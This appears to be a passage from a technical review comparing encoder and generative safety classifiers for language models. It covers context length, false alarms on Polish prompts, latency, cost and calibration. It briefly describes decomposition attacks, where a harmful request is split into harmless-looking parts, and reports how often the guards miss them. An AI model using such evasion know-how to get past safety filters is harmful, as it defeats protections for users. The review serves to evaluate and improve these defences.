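The maximum input length varies widely among encoders, despite their reputation for handling only short inputs. GLiNER Guard accepts at most 384 tokens, usually fewer than 300 English words, which Minko and colleagues identify as a weakness on long texts. Weller and colleagues trained Ettin on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, which is enough for many conversations.

Jeon and colleagues gave their encoders only the final question and response. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a request into harmless-looking parts. Ettin 150M missed 51% of the harmful responses obtained this way and 31% of those from single-turn prompts. Jeon and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of encoders, which seems too strong because the encoders never received the earlier turns. The JailbreakBench judge, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, missed 57% of the same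 decomposition attacks.

Ettin 400M missed only 12%. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to its size, but its threshold also flagged far more items of every kind.

Missing context also causes errors for GLiGuard. The Aegis 2.0 benchmark includes fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", labelled unsafe because of the conversation they came from. A classifier given only the fragment could label it correctly only by luck. None of the studies cited here compared an encoder and a generative guard of known quality on full conversations.

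### False alarms on ordinary messages

Wróbel and colleagues ran a more realistic test than these benchmarks, using 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users of language models. Annotators reviewed every prompt that at least one classifier had flagged, applying each classifier's own definition of harm. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier | Type | Precision | FPR | Correct flags | False alarms |
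|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 124M | encoder | 77.7% | 0.6% | 66 | 19 |
| Bielik Guard 443M | encoder | 75.3% | 0.7% | 67 | 22 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard 124M | encoder | 31.6% | 4.7% | 65 | 141 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | generative | 13.6% | 9.3% | 44 | 279 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | generative | 7.8% | 16.5% | 42 | 495 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | generative | 11.4% | 17.2% | 66 | 515 |

Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each made 66 correct flags, but Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms. This is a large practical difference for an operator choosing a ready-made filter for Polish.

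This comparison is weak evidence about architecture, though. HerBERT-PL-Guard is also an encoder and has as many parameters as the smaller Bielik Guard, but it had seven times as many false alarms. Its training data includes examples translated from English, while Bielik Guard was trained on texts written in Polish. The generative guards cover many languages, and Wróbel and colleagues used only the smallest Qwen3Guard. All the classifiers ran at their default thresholds, so higher thresholds might have removed many of the generative guards' false alarms.

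The study also can't measure recall, because nobody labelled the prompts that every classifier marked as safe. The equal counts of correct flags don't show that recall was equal, since each classifier used its own definition of harm, and Bielik Guard's covers only five categories.

Bielik Guard's smaller encoder has a lower false positive rate than an earlier version, but it also misses more harmful prompts. The earlier version had a false positive rate of 1.2% and caught 70% of harmful prompts in a separate set, mostly about crime. The current version has half that false positive rate and catches 56%. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the difference solely to a corrected threshold. However, AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell on that set, from 0.974 to 0.959, so something else must have changed too.

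### Speed and cost

In published comparisons, encoders are about 3 to nearly 200 times faster than generative classifiers. The table gives the time per request when a GPU handles one request at a time.

| Study and hardware | Classifier | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, V100 | Ettin 150M | 16 |
| | Ettin 400M | 20 |
| | Llama Guard 4 12B | 917 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, A100, 64 to 1,024 input tokens | GLiGuard 0.3B | 26 to 73 |
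| | ShieldGemma 27B | 85 to 314 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 426 to 486 |
| Minko and colleagues, A100 | GLiNER Guard, compact | 19 to 20 |
| | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 51 |
| | WildGuard 7B | 744 |

Output length explains much of the variation in speed. ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard but takes a fifth of the time on short inputs, because it outputs only "Yes" or "No". Qwen3Guard outputs several tokens, each requiring a separate pass through the network, so its time barely depends on the length of the message. An operator who needs only the token score can stop after the first pass and avoid most of the delay.

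Minko and colleagues' results also show that a generative guard can be fast. YuFeng-XGuard took 51 milliseconds, less than three times as long as the encoders, and its average F1 on five safety tests was 86.4, compared with 76.9 for the best GLiNER Guard. This weakens the case for a cascade. In one configuration, a compact encoder passes 62% of prompts to YuFeng-XGuard. At the measured speeds, the average time would be 20 + 0.62 × 51 = 52 milliseconds, no faster than YuFeng-XGuard alone, and F1 on multilingual prompts falls from 85.8 to 81.1.

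Batching requests speeds up encoders more than generative models. GLiGuard processed three times as many messages per second as ShieldGemma with one request at a time, and 13 times as many with batches of 16 (253 against 19.6). A small model leaves much of a GPU idle on a single short message, and batching uses that spare capacity. In a test with many simultaneous users, a compact GLiNER Guard handled 194 requests per second on one A100, and 99% of them finished within 0.9 seconds. Most of the 0.9 seconds was presumably spent waiting in a queue, since a single request takes only 20 milliseconds.

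Jeon and colleagues reported the highest ratio. In batches of eight, Ettin 150M processed 244.8 items per second and Llama Guard 4 processed 1.31, a factor of 187. The factor was 58 when the models processed one item at a time. Batching raised Llama Guard 4's throughput by only a fifth, much less than Qwen3Guard 8B gained in Zaratiana and colleagues' test, so a better serving setup could probably narrow the gap. Jeon and colleagues' median latency of 3.6 milliseconds for Ettin appears to be the time for a whole batch divided by eight, in which case a user would wait about 30 milliseconds.

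The machine in that test cost $22.03 per hour. At the measured speeds, classifying a million items would cost about $25 with Ettin 150M and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4. Decision models can also be cheap. At Jev's listed price, a million 500-token messages would cost $21. For an operator with little traffic, labelling data and maintaining an encoder could easily cost more than the encoder saves on computation.

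### Missing comparisons of calibration

An encoder's scores are easy to obtain, but researchers rarely check whether they are calibrated. The papers on GLiGuard, GLiNER Guard and Bielik Guard report no ECE, and Minko and colleagues list calibration as future work. Hu's Safety-Flag study found that guard models had lower ECE on average than general-purpose models, but all the models it tested were generative.

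Kasa and colleagues plot ECE for encoders and generative models on the same items, including tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Their models are small and not pretrained, and about 77% of the tweets are labelled offensive. None of the studies cited here measures ECE for a pretrained encoder and a generative guard on the same safety items, or reports recall for both at a fixed false positive rate of 1% or lower.

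AUROC comparisons also need care. On the subset where the judges largely agreed, Jeon and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.988 for Ettin 150M, 0.801 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.666 for Llama Guard 4. The encoder's AUROC is computed from its full range of scores, but the Llama Guard figures use only the written labels, so all flagged items tie. With no false positives in that subset, AUROC is the average of recall and 1. Llama Guard 3's recall of 0.603 gives (0.603 + 1) / 2 = 0.801, as reported. Jeon and colleagues ran both Llama Guard models on their own infrastructure, so they could have read the token scores and compared ranking, calibration and recall at a low false positive rate on the same 42,899 items.
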